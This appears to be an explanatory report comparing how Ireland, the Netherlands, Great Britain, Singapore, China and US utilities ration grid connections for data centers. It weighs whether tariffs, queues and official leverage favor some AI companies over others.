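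Ireland also screens out speculative requests without requiring large deposits. The first instalment of the application fee is only €7,000, but the developer must have a planning application that the authorities have accepted as valid and a binding agreement with the plant's builder. An applicant whose generators already hold connection offers should get its own offer in about seven and a half months. If the generators have just applied, it can take 18 months.

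The policy doesn't reopen Dublin to new data centers, though, because it requires them to bring generators that the grid there can't accept. EirGrid calls the greater Dublin area "fully constrained." When a line faults, current surges toward the fault from every nearby generator, and circuit breakers have to interrupt it. In Dublin these surges are already close to or above what the equipment can safely handle, so EirGrid can't connect more generators to the lower-voltage parts of the city's transmission network until it has built more 400-kilovolt lines.

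EirGrid thinks that outside Dublin, Galway, Limerick and Cork could each take 50 to 100 megawatts, or 150 to 300 megawatts in total. Developers have expressed interest in about 6,000 further megawatts, and EirGrid advises them to assume connections from the mid-2030s. So the policy formally ended the moratorium, but most developers still can't connect. Those who move west may also fail to get planning permission. *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that a US company chose County Mayo because of the constraints around Dublin, then lost its planning permission over climate concerns.

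The policy has critics on both sides. The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who thinks the "stroke of a pen" could fix the delays, which is hard to reconcile with EirGrid's account of the equipment in Dublin. Three environmental groups have sued the regulator, and Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026) argues that the rules would lock the country into expensive, polluting gas. They are right that the first years are a weak point. A 100-megawatt data center that waited until the sixth year to buy any renewable power would by then have used more than 5 terawatt-hours of electricity, about a sixth of Ireland's annual use. The High Court began hearing the case in mid-November. The regulator's lawyers answered that its primary role is to protect security of supply, according to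 The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026).

The rules deal less with who pays for the wires. The Irish Times' *Households ‘put on the hook’ for cost of data centre expansion* (2026) describes a report suggesting that Irish consumers pay disproportionately more for electricity than large data centers do. Building a power plant next to a data center doesn't change how the regulator divides the cost of the grid.

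### The Netherlands: a list of social priorities

The Dutch shortage is mainly a shortage of wires. Data centers use under 5 percent of the country's electricity and are a small part of the cause. Factories have been switching from gas to electricity, and households have been buying heat pumps and electric cars, faster than the grid companies can lay cables. By mid-2025 nearly 12,000 large customers were waiting for a new or bigger connection, and the delays were affecting schools and housing projects as well as companies. Grid companies have warned that parts of the province of Utrecht could run out of grid capacity even for ordinary new homes.

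Until 2024, Dutch grid companies had to serve customers in the order they applied. That April the regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets, decided that some could go ahead of others, and the change took effect in October. When capacity becomes available where the grid is full, it goes first to customers who relieve the congestion, such as a battery that charges when the lines are lightly used. Next come safety services, including defense, the police and emergency health care, and then basic needs such as drinking water, schools and housing. Everyone else, including data centers, is served in order of application.

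Suppose 10 megawatts become available at a substation. A warehouse applied first for 4 megawatts, then a data center for 6, and later a school for 1 and a housing project for 5. In date order, the warehouse and the data center take all 10. Under the priority list, the school and the housing project take 6 megawatts and the warehouse takes the other 4, so the data center waits. If a battery owner offers to free another 3 megawatts, the battery goes first, but the extra 3 are too few for the data center.

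The Dutch priority list can't add any capacity, so each project that moves up pushes another back. This is hardest on companies that aren't on the list. A bakery that wants to replace its gas ovens, for example, can wait for years while new schools and housing projects overtake it. In 2025 a Dutch tribunal told the regulator to better justify its choices about which projects get priority.

The Netherlands uses planning law to keep the largest data centers out of most of the country. In 2022, after a dispute over a campus that Meta planned at Zeewolde, the national government restricted sites of more than 10 hectares and 70 megawatts to two areas in the north. Amsterdam decided in 2025 to allow no new data centers until at least 2030.

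### Great Britain: a large deposit, then a priority list

Contracted requests from new electricity users in Great Britain rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem. Data centers account for about 73 of those gigawatts, in roughly 315 projects. The country's peak demand in 2025 was 45 gigawatts. As in Texas, it had cost little to join the queue or stay in it.

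Ofgem proposed two remedies in July 2026. The first is a commitment fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt for data centers above 40 megawatts. A developer would have to provide security for the full amount when it accepts a connection offer, and would get it back when the site is switched on or lose it on leaving the queue. At $1.30 to the pound, the fee is 7 to 21 times the collateral Oncor holds per megawatt in Texas. Five speculative applications for 500 megawatts each would put at least £594 million at risk.

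A fee that large will also hurt some honest developers. A company whose local council refuses planning permission could lose at least £119 million on a 500-megawatt project unless the final rules exempt it. Ofgem's consultation closed in September without settling the exact percentage, and Ofgem says it wants the lowest burden that will achieve its aim.

The second remedy is a set of milestones. Developers would have to show that they have the money, have ordered equipment with long delivery times and have a credible customer for the computing. The customer requirement is the most useful because the questions about duplicate requests in Texas and PJM don't detect when several developers are courting the same AI company. Developers who don't sign the company could lose their places. Ofgem wants to apply both measures to projects already in the queue. Texas and New Jersey exempted many earlier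 projects from parts of their laws, which would make little sense in Britain, where the earlier projects are the problem.

The UK government has also proposed reordering the queue, separately from Ofgem's measures to shorten it. Under the plans in *Government to tackle speculative demand grid connection requests*, the government would prioritize strategically important projects, including AI data centers and industrial sites. Once a project has that status, the national system operator would reserve capacity for it, offer it capacity that failed projects give up, and favor it when forming future queues. The law firm Burges Salmon says such projects could "leapfrog others in the queue." Another firm, Slaughter and May, notes that no statute gives data centers a formal fast track, so developers can't demand this treatment as a right.

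In AI Growth Zones, areas the UK government has chosen for data centers, developers can get cheaper electricity as well as help with connections. Baker McKenzie's *UK government policy paper delivering AI Growth Zones* (2026) gives the discounts for a 500-megawatt site as £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North-East of England. For a site drawing 500 megawatts all year, the Scottish discount is worth about £105 million. It makes sense to favor Scotland because wind farms there often have to switch off when the lines south are full, and customers across the country pay for that.

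HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) estimates that the UK needs 6 gigawatts of AI data centers by 2030, about a twelfth of the data center requests in the queue. In October 2026 the government set conditions for giving strategic data centers extra help. Each one has to cover the energy costs it creates, fund a local benefit plan and report its energy and water use each year, among other things. Much of this resembles the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in the United States, but a British developer that fails the tests loses its claim to a faster connection. Lawyers say the conditions are still too uncertain for developers to plan around, according to Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions*.

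This causes friction over housing. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned builders in three west London boroughs that some new homes might have to wait until the mid-2030s for power, partly because data centers had reserved so much of it. The network companies later found ways to connect many of the smaller housing projects sooner, but the shortage remains. According to a study by the engineering firm Buro Happold, described in New Energy World's *Great Britain moves to expel speculative data centre projects* (2026), data center projects in London wait an average of 7 to 13 years, compared with 3 to 7 in competing European cities. A housing project usually connects to local wires and doesn't compete directly for a place in the national queue, but it can still depend on the same substation as a data center with a reserved place. When the government describes strategic demand, it emphasizes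 AI and industry.

### Singapore's competition and China's map

Singapore stopped approving most new data centers in 2019, when data centers used about 7 percent of its electricity. The island has little land and almost no room for wind or solar farms. In 2022 the government began taking applications again through a competition for about 60 megawatts. Applicants had to show what their project would do for the economy and keep the site's total power use to at most 1.3 megawatts for each megawatt that reached its computers. The government received more than 20 proposals and in July 2023 chose four, from Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance. Together they got about 80 megawatts, less than the single data center in the earlier examples. A second round, opened in December 2025, offered at least 200 megawatts and asked for half the power to come from green sources.

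A competition suits a place with very little grid capacity to give out. Unlike a queue, it rewards efficiency directly, and speculative applicants gain nothing by applying early. But officials have to judge economic value in advance, and outsiders can see who won much more easily than why. Much of the demand also moved to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, which had almost no data centers in 2021 and within a few years had one of the largest clusters in Southeast Asia. Cheap land and power would have drawn some of those data centers anyway. By 2024 Johor had set up its own committee to vet proposals and was turning down nearly a third of them.

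China's government decides where data centers should go before developers apply. A 2022 national plan, "East Data, West Computing," named eight regions as computing hubs. It steers work that can tolerate delay, such as storage and large batch jobs, toward western provinces with spare wind, solar and coal power. Work that needs quick answers can stay near the eastern cities. The plan partly avoids the problem Zhou and colleagues found at Childress, Texas, where data centers could overload the local lines. But it has also produced waste, because local governments built ahead of demand. In 2025 Reuters reported that some facilities were using only 20 to 30 percent of their computing capacity.

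### Who openly ranks the uses of power?

| Place | What decides who connects | Does a public body rank uses? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Date of application within each priority group | Yes, with safety and basic needs ahead of ordinary business |
| Great Britain (proposed) | Fee and milestones, then strategic status | Yes, with selected AI and industrial projects ahead |
| Ireland | Own generation, renewables, location | Partly, since the conditions apply only to data centers |
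| Singapore | Competition on efficiency and economic value | Only among data centers |
| China | National plan for where computing goes | Partly, by the type of computing and its location |
| United States | Mostly date, money posted and progress | Rarely, and mostly through temporary pauses |

The Dutch and British lists set nearly opposite priorities. If a housing project and an AI data center both want the last capacity at a substation, the housing project goes first in the Netherlands. In Britain, the data center could have that capacity reserved for it if the government calls it strategic. Most American utilities would decide by who applied first and who could put up the money, with no priority for housing.

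The American approach also favors some uses over others, but implicitly. Rules that give priority to applicants who have money and apply early tend to put data centers ahead of schools, because a school district can't reserve capacity years in advance. A published priority list at least lets low-ranked customers see the ranking and challenge it, as happened in the Netherlands. But the list depends on who is in government and what they want to promote. Britain's 6-gigawatt goal depends on a guess about how much AI computing the country will need in 2030. If that guess is too high, other customers will have waited behind data centers unnecessarily.

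Ireland requires a data center drawing 100 megawatts to build a power plant, but not a factory drawing the same amount. This difference in treatment comes closest to the question FERC raised when it rejected PJM's plan. The Irish regulator, the CRU, can defend the rule as PJM could have, by pointing to data centers' share of the growth in demand. But the CRU regulates the whole country's electricity system, so it didn't have to worry about intruding on the authority of 13 states. European law still requires grid companies to give objective reasons when they refuse a connection, and the Irish rule has not yet been upheld in its first court case.

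## Do these rules decide who can build AI?

American rules rarely rank data centers against other users, such as schools, but their financial and readiness tests can favor some AI companies over others. The rules determine who gets a large grid connection and when. A company needs connected sites to run many chips, and it needs many chips to train or sell the most capable AI models. If all of that holds, utility regulators influence who can build AI.

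Researchers know roughly who owns the chips, and utilities report how much their lists of requests shrink when applicants have to put up money. But nobody seems to have measured whether a tariff, queue rule or moratorium changed which companies got sites. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reviewed policies in 17 markets and concluded that most are too new even to show how long data centers wait for a connection. Claims about competition are therefore inferences from the terms of the rules and from what companies have done so far.

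### How each rule could favor some companies

Collateral and minimum payments favor companies with strong balance sheets. Under AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, a customer with high credit ratings and enough cash posts no collateral, while everyone else must guarantee half of the contract's total minimum charges at signing. Even a large company can fall short. Oracle is one of the five largest owners of AI chips, but S&P rated it BBB in 2025, two notches below the required rating. A small builder can qualify through a sponsor that co-signs the contract, because the utility also counts the sponsor's finances. The sponsor would most likely be the technology company that will rent the building, so the rule may keep small builders in business while making them depend on big tenants.

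Rules that require matching supply favor companies that can sign long power contracts, since a lender financing a power plant wants a customer that will still be paying in 15 or 20 years. In June 2025 Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 megawatts from the Susquehanna nuclear plant through 2042, and Meta agreed to buy the output of an Illinois nuclear plant for 20 years. An AI startup with two years of cash can't credibly promise that. But both plants already existed, so under a strict matching rule even Amazon and Meta would have to pay for new supply.

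Non-firm service favors companies whose work can pause or move to another region. Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, predicts that customers who arrive ready to reduce their use will get power faster. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) argues that today's training clusters have no incentive to reduce their use, partly because typical demand response programs pay only $30 to $50 per kilowatt-year. That is at most $50 million a year for a 1-gigawatt site, far less than an earlier connection is worth. Such a site costs nearly $1 million an hour to own and run, so about 50 idle hours would use up the payment.

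Moratoria and frozen queues favor companies that already hold approved sites. When AEP Ohio's tariff took effect, data centers with existing contracts kept their older terms, and ERCOT's first batch study lets projects already running or fully studied keep their places. If new approvals become harder to get, approved sites should sell for more. This is also an inference, because there seems to be no public record of their prices.

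Some terms help newcomers. Upfront payments clear out speculators holding capacity that a serious small builder could use. AEP Ohio also lets a customer transfer up to a quarter of its reserved capacity to another data center, but both must attest that no money changed hands beyond the cost of the transfer, so customers can't profit by hoarding capacity and transferring it. (A rich buyer could presumably still acquire the whole company that holds the contract.) Martucci (2026) reports in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* that the average size threshold for these tariffs has risen sharply since early 2025, which should leave more small data centers outside them.

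### A 1-gigawatt campus under Ohio's tariff

Suppose a company reserves 1,000 megawatts from AEP Ohio and takes four years to build up to it. It pays $100,000 for the load study. Its reserved capacity is 500 megawatts in the first year, then 650, 800 and 900, and the full 1,000 for the remaining eight years. AEP Ohio bills for at least 85 percent of each amount.

The price changes regularly, so the example assumes a monthly charge of $8 per kilowatt, mostly for transmission. The minimum payment is then $82 million a year at full size and $885 million over the 12-year contract. The collateral is half the 12-year total, about $443 million. To avoid posting it, the company needs the credit ratings and more than $4.4 billion in cash.

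Leaving early wouldn't reduce the bill. A customer with a four-year build-up can terminate only after the ninth year, and it then owes three more years of minimum charges, so it still pays for 12 years. If it cancels before the connection is ready, it has to reimburse the utility for everything built so far.

AEP Ohio doesn't require matching supply. Under a rule that did, the campus would need about 1,200 megawatts of new gas plants, including a reserve, which would cost $3 billion at the $2,500 per kilowatt assumed earlier.

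Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates that the chips and buildings at the 1.1-gigawatt campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion, or about $32 billion per gigawatt.

| Item | Cost | Share of the cost of chips and buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral, returned if the customer pays its bills | $443 million | 1.4% |
| Minimum payments over 12 years | $885 million | 2.8% |
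| New gas plants, if a rule required them | $3 billion | 9.4% |
| Chips and buildings | $32 billion | 100% |

The manufacturer Foxconn estimates that a site with Nvidia's next generation of hardware could cost $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At that price, the minimum payments' share falls even further, to 1.9 percent.

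A campus running near full power would owe most of the minimum payment anyway. The tariff costs more only if the campus uses much less power than it reserved. AEP Ohio (2026) bills other large customers for at least 60 percent of what they reserve. If the campus never used more than half of its reservation, it would pay for 850 megawatts under the tariff instead of 600, a difference of $24 million a year.

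Waiting costs much more than any of this. Epoch AI puts the full cost of a typical 1-gigawatt campus at $8.5 billion a year, with the chips and buildings spread over their useful lives. Its assumptions imply about $590 million a year for electricity, or 7 percent. Most of the other $7.9 billion accrues whether or not the campus has power, so a finished campus that can't switch on loses about $660 million a month. Twelve years of minimum payments cost about as much as six weeks of waiting. (Epoch's gigawatt counts only the computing equipment. With cooling, the site would draw up to 14 percent more, and the tariff figures would rise to match.)

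So the tariff will matter little to a company that can afford the chips, but the connection date will matter a lot. The collateral is a bigger problem for a developer who hopes to find a tenant later, because it is due at signing, before the developer has any rent and probably before a bank will lend. A developer with $200 million of its own can't post $443 million in collateral, even for a good site.

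### Who holds the computing and the sites

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate is based on tracking chip purchases and misses some owners.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the data center capacity they use, mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year before. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. Amazon told investors in October 2025 that it had added 3.8 gigawatts of power in 12 months, more than the two labs' combined capacity, though Amazon's figure includes ordinary cloud computing.

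Smaller builders also hold sites, and the large companies rent from them. CoreWeave, which began as a cryptocurrency miner and now rents out AI chips, reported about 590 megawatts running and 2.9 gigawatts under contract in September 2025. Its customers include OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta.

Cryptocurrency miners spent years collecting large grid connections in places with cheap power, and AI companies now want those connections. In November 2025 Microsoft signed a $9.7 billion, five-year contract with the miner IREN for computing at Childress, Texas. Zhou and colleagues found that the lines there couldn't carry another 5 gigawatts, so a newcomer would find it hard to get a connection like IREN's. At a former coal plant in western New York, the miner TeraWulf leased space to a small cloud company called Fluidstack. Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease payments and received the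 right to about 14 percent of TeraWulf in return. Lenders wanted Google's credit behind a small tenant, and the sponsor clause in AEP Ohio's tariff would lead a small builder to look for the same kind of backing.

Some buyers acquire data center companies instead of leasing space from them. In December 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, agreed to pay $4.75 billion plus debt for Intersect Power, which develops power plants and data centers together. Two months earlier, a group of investors that included Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI had agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, which had about 5 gigawatts of capacity running or planned, for $40 billion. These purchases show that companies will pay a lot for power and sites, but not how much of the price comes from grid rules, because the prices also cover land, staff and finished buildings.

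xAI went furthest in avoiding the queue, with the gas turbines it brought to Memphis. It got a very large site running quickly, but by May 2026 it had agreed to rent that whole site, Colossus 1, to Anthropic, along with part of the next one. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year. xAI's speed in getting power did not keep a rival from using it, because the rival had enough money to rent it. On the other hand, Anthropic now depends on a competitor for an important part of its computing.

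### Which officials gain leverage

When a month's delay costs $660 million, anyone who can cause one has something to bargain with.

| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Governors | Freeze state permits, appoint utility commissioners in many states | Legislatures, courts, elections |
| State utility commissions | Approve tariffs and contracts, order a utility to resume connections | They must give reasons on a public record |
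| FERC | Set the terms of transmission service and its studies | It can't choose among retail customers |
| White House and Energy Department | Lease federal land, issue emergency orders, nominate FERC commissioners | Courts, the Senate, state control of retail power |
| Utilities | Estimate connection dates, choose the order of upgrades, negotiate contracts | Commission review, where it is thorough |
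| Grid operators | Forecast demand, group and sort requests | FERC, or the state commission in Texas |

Governors have used their leverage most visibly. Governor Abbott stopped the Texas approvals with only a letter, according to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026), and ERCOT postponed its batch study the same day. The utility American Electric Power had recently disclosed that it submitted about 45 gigawatts of possible demand to ERCOT, Argus Media reported. Nine months earlier Abbott had called Texas the "epicenter of AI development," but by August he was saying that AI companies had "dug their own grave," according to Tech Brew. A developer who chose Texas in 2025 because the state welcomed AI companies couldn't have planned for this change.

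A small number of people hold this leverage. SemiAnalysis expects 13 states to host 70 percent of the data center capacity opening in 2028, and ten of those states elected governors in November, according to *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* (Linford, 2026).

Utilities also influence who gets power, though less visibly. AEP Ohio says it will try to serve requests in order, but it also groups customers by the regional upgrade they need, and its engineers estimate when each group can switch on. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) reports that Alabama Power blacked out every key term in the data center contracts it filed. The utility also proposed that future contracts take effect after 45 days unless regulators object. Pomerantz works for a group that campaigns against utilities, but readers can check the filings. A rival AI company couldn't tell from such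 a contract whether the utility had offered someone else a better deal.

The largest customers have leverage of their own. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that a few buyers may be big enough to affect how a utility plans its grid and still be free to choose another jurisdiction. A state that sets strict terms therefore has to guess whether the company would go elsewhere.

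So far officials seem to have used these powers on data centers as a group. The audits, freezes and tariffs described earlier don't single out OpenAI or Google. An official who wanted to favor one company would probably do it less openly, by changing when a study is done or how fast a permit is issued, and that would be very hard to detect. Officials lose most of this leverage once a site is running. A governor can delay a campus that needs an air permit, but cutting off power to one already running is much harder.

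### Federal land and national security

The federal government has two ways to put a project ahead of others, and one is to offer it federal land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, to offer to data center developers. A developer there avoids the council votes and referendums that stopped projects elsewhere. It still needs power from a utility or its own plant, and the utility's other customers are still waiting for transformers.

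The White House has more direct influence over who gets power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), because the federal government owns it and the president appoints its board. The board votes on very large new customers, and in November 2024 it approved 150 megawatts for xAI in Memphis.

The other way is to treat AI as a matter of national security. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to start designating AI data centers at its sites, or run in coordination with them, as critical defense facilities. Under the Federal Power Act, that status lets the department order special protection for their power supply, but only after the president declares a grid security emergency, such as a cyberattack, a physical attack or a solar storm. An ordinary shortage on a hot evening doesn't count. The Defense Production Act is broader. It lets the president move defense orders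 ahead of others, which could in principle get one data center builder its transformers sooner by delaying another's.

FERC's duty to prevent undue discrimination works against such favoritism. A utility can't give one transmission customer better terms than another in the same position, and a company that loses its place to a favored rival can file a complaint. This principle helped defeat PJM's plan to curtail new loads first. But it has two large gaps. The law forbids only "undue" preference, so FERC could decide that national security justifies a faster connection, though nobody has tested that for a commercial data center. The rule also doesn't prohibit terms that are equal on paper. If every customer must post $443 million or show $4.4 billion in cash, FERC would probably see no discrimination, even though only a handful of companies can comply easily.

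FERC is also less independent of the White House than it used to be. The president already nominates its members and picks its chair, and a February 2025 executive order requires independent agencies to submit significant rules for White House review.

*The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (2026) warns that priority lanes for large loads take engineers away from the ordinary queue. If so, a company that relies on a new solar farm in that queue may wait longer because another company's data center got priority.

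### Do chips, money and turbines matter more?

A skeptic could argue, with good evidence, that these rules are secondary because most companies run out of chips or money before they run out of grid capacity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that additions of AI computing capacity are doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Such growth would be hard to explain if grid rules tightly limited the whole industry.

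Reports of widespread cancellations also look exaggerated. In spring 2026, several news outlets repeated a claim that half of the US capacity due that year would be late or canceled, though they blamed a shortage of electrical equipment, not regulation. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, reject the claim and urge people to check individual filings. They work at SemiAnalysis, which has an interest in the answer, but checking filings is more reliable than repeating a headline.

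Power has sometimes been a tighter limit than chips. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his problem was power and that he could end up with chips in storage because he had nowhere to plug them in. A year later, *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein 2026) describes a tight supply of chips and memory. The main shortage seems to shift between power and hardware. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026, which shows that running chips were scarce but not whether the cause was a lack of chips or a lack of power.

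A company with sites already connected to the grid may also get chips sooner, because a chipmaker with more orders than chips has a strong reason to ship first to customers who can plug them in. This is a plausible inference, but chipmakers don't publish how they decide which customers to supply first.

Money may well be the main limit on who can build AI. Epoch AI reports that capital spending at the five largest cloud companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to borrow or raise the rest. Almost no company could afford a $32 billion campus, even without the $443 million collateral.

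*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, a news summary of an analysis by the research firm Bernstein, puts generators and turbines at only about 6 percent of a data center's cost and transformers at about 5 percent. But a campus can't open without this equipment, and regulators can't speed up its delivery.

Chips matter more than grid rules in deciding which countries can build AI. China has plenty of electricity and a government that plans where computing goes, yet only about 10 percent of the world's AI computing has gone there since 2022, against 72 percent in the United States, according to Bogaart and colleagues. American export controls explain much of that gap, and no Chinese grid rule could close it.

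Within the United States, the grid rules probably matter most for companies that already have chips and money and are competing on speed. That group is small but includes most frontier AI companies. A six-month delay in connecting a finished 1-gigawatt campus would cost one of them about $4 billion, and its rivals could get ahead in the meantime.

### Do builders leave?

If a state's rules are too strict, builders can go to another state, leave the grid or move abroad. *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), by the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AEP Ohio's tariff risks driving data centers to other states.

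The main evidence is that AEP Ohio cut its projection of new demand from 30,000 megawatts to about 5,700, as The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) reported in February. That is well below the 13,000 in the count cited earlier, probably because the two measure different stages of commitment. Neither number shows where the missing projects went. The Buckeye Institute itself expects Ohio's data center demand to grow from about 600 megawatts to as much as 3,700 by 2030, based on signed agreements. Some customers may have signed before the tariff, but growth of up to sixfold doesn't suggest that developers are leaving Ohio in large numbers.

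Leaving the grid is a more serious possibility. Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered campus in West Texas with no grid connection, and Microsoft is planning one of about 2 gigawatts with Chevron 30 miles away, Pomerantz reports. He blames waits for a grid connection that can reach five to seven years. He also notes that many of the other off-grid projects will probably never be built. At $2,500 per kilowatt, 7.6 gigawatts of gas plants would cost $19 billion before any spare units, so even fewer companies can afford to leave the grid than to connect to it. Strict connection rules could therefore increase the largest companies' advantage by pushing everyone toward an option only they can afford. The Texas permit freeze has partly blocked that option for now.

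Few of the largest sites have gone abroad. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) describes Epoch AI's list of more than 60 very large AI data centers that were running or under construction in July 2026, three of them in China. Some big projects are going to the Persian Gulf, including a 1-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and its partners announced in May 2025. But that campus needs American chips, which require an export license from the Commerce Department, so a company that moves abroad to avoid a governor's restrictions may still need federal approval.

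The 60-odd giant campuses on the same list account for about 27 percent of the world's AI computing, so most of it is in smaller places. A company can spread the work of answering users' requests over many buildings, some of them below the 25 or 50 megawatts at which many of the rules begin. Training the largest models is harder to spread out, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

### Concentration came first

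The timing also suggests that these rules did not create today's concentration. The five cloud companies already owned 63 percent of AI computing in early 2024. AEP Ohio's tariff took effect in July 2025, most of the other large-load tariffs are newer, and the moratoria multiplied in 2026. Data centers that opened by the end of 2025 mostly got their connections years before, so these rules contributed very little to the rise to 71 percent. Any effect would appear from 2027 on, in sites that developers are signing for now.

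The old rules may have helped incumbents more than the new ones do. Companies that asked for large connections before 2023 faced short queues, low fees and private contracts with utilities, and they still hold those connections. A newcomer in 2026 pays more and waits longer for a connection of the same size. Newcomers face a similar disadvantage with most scarce things that governments start to ration, and they would face it here even if every tariff were fair.

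Concentration in data centers hasn't yet produced the same concentration in AI models. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains, finds that the three largest cloud companies have 63 percent of the cloud market. But on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many AI models, the largest supplier had only 19 percent of use. Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 leading models the paper counted for 2025, and American ones released 68, though China has far fewer chips. OpenRouter's users are probably more sensitive to price than most, and a count of models is a poor measure of their quality. Computing matters more for the most capable models. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and Anthropic rents most of its computing from companies that also build models.
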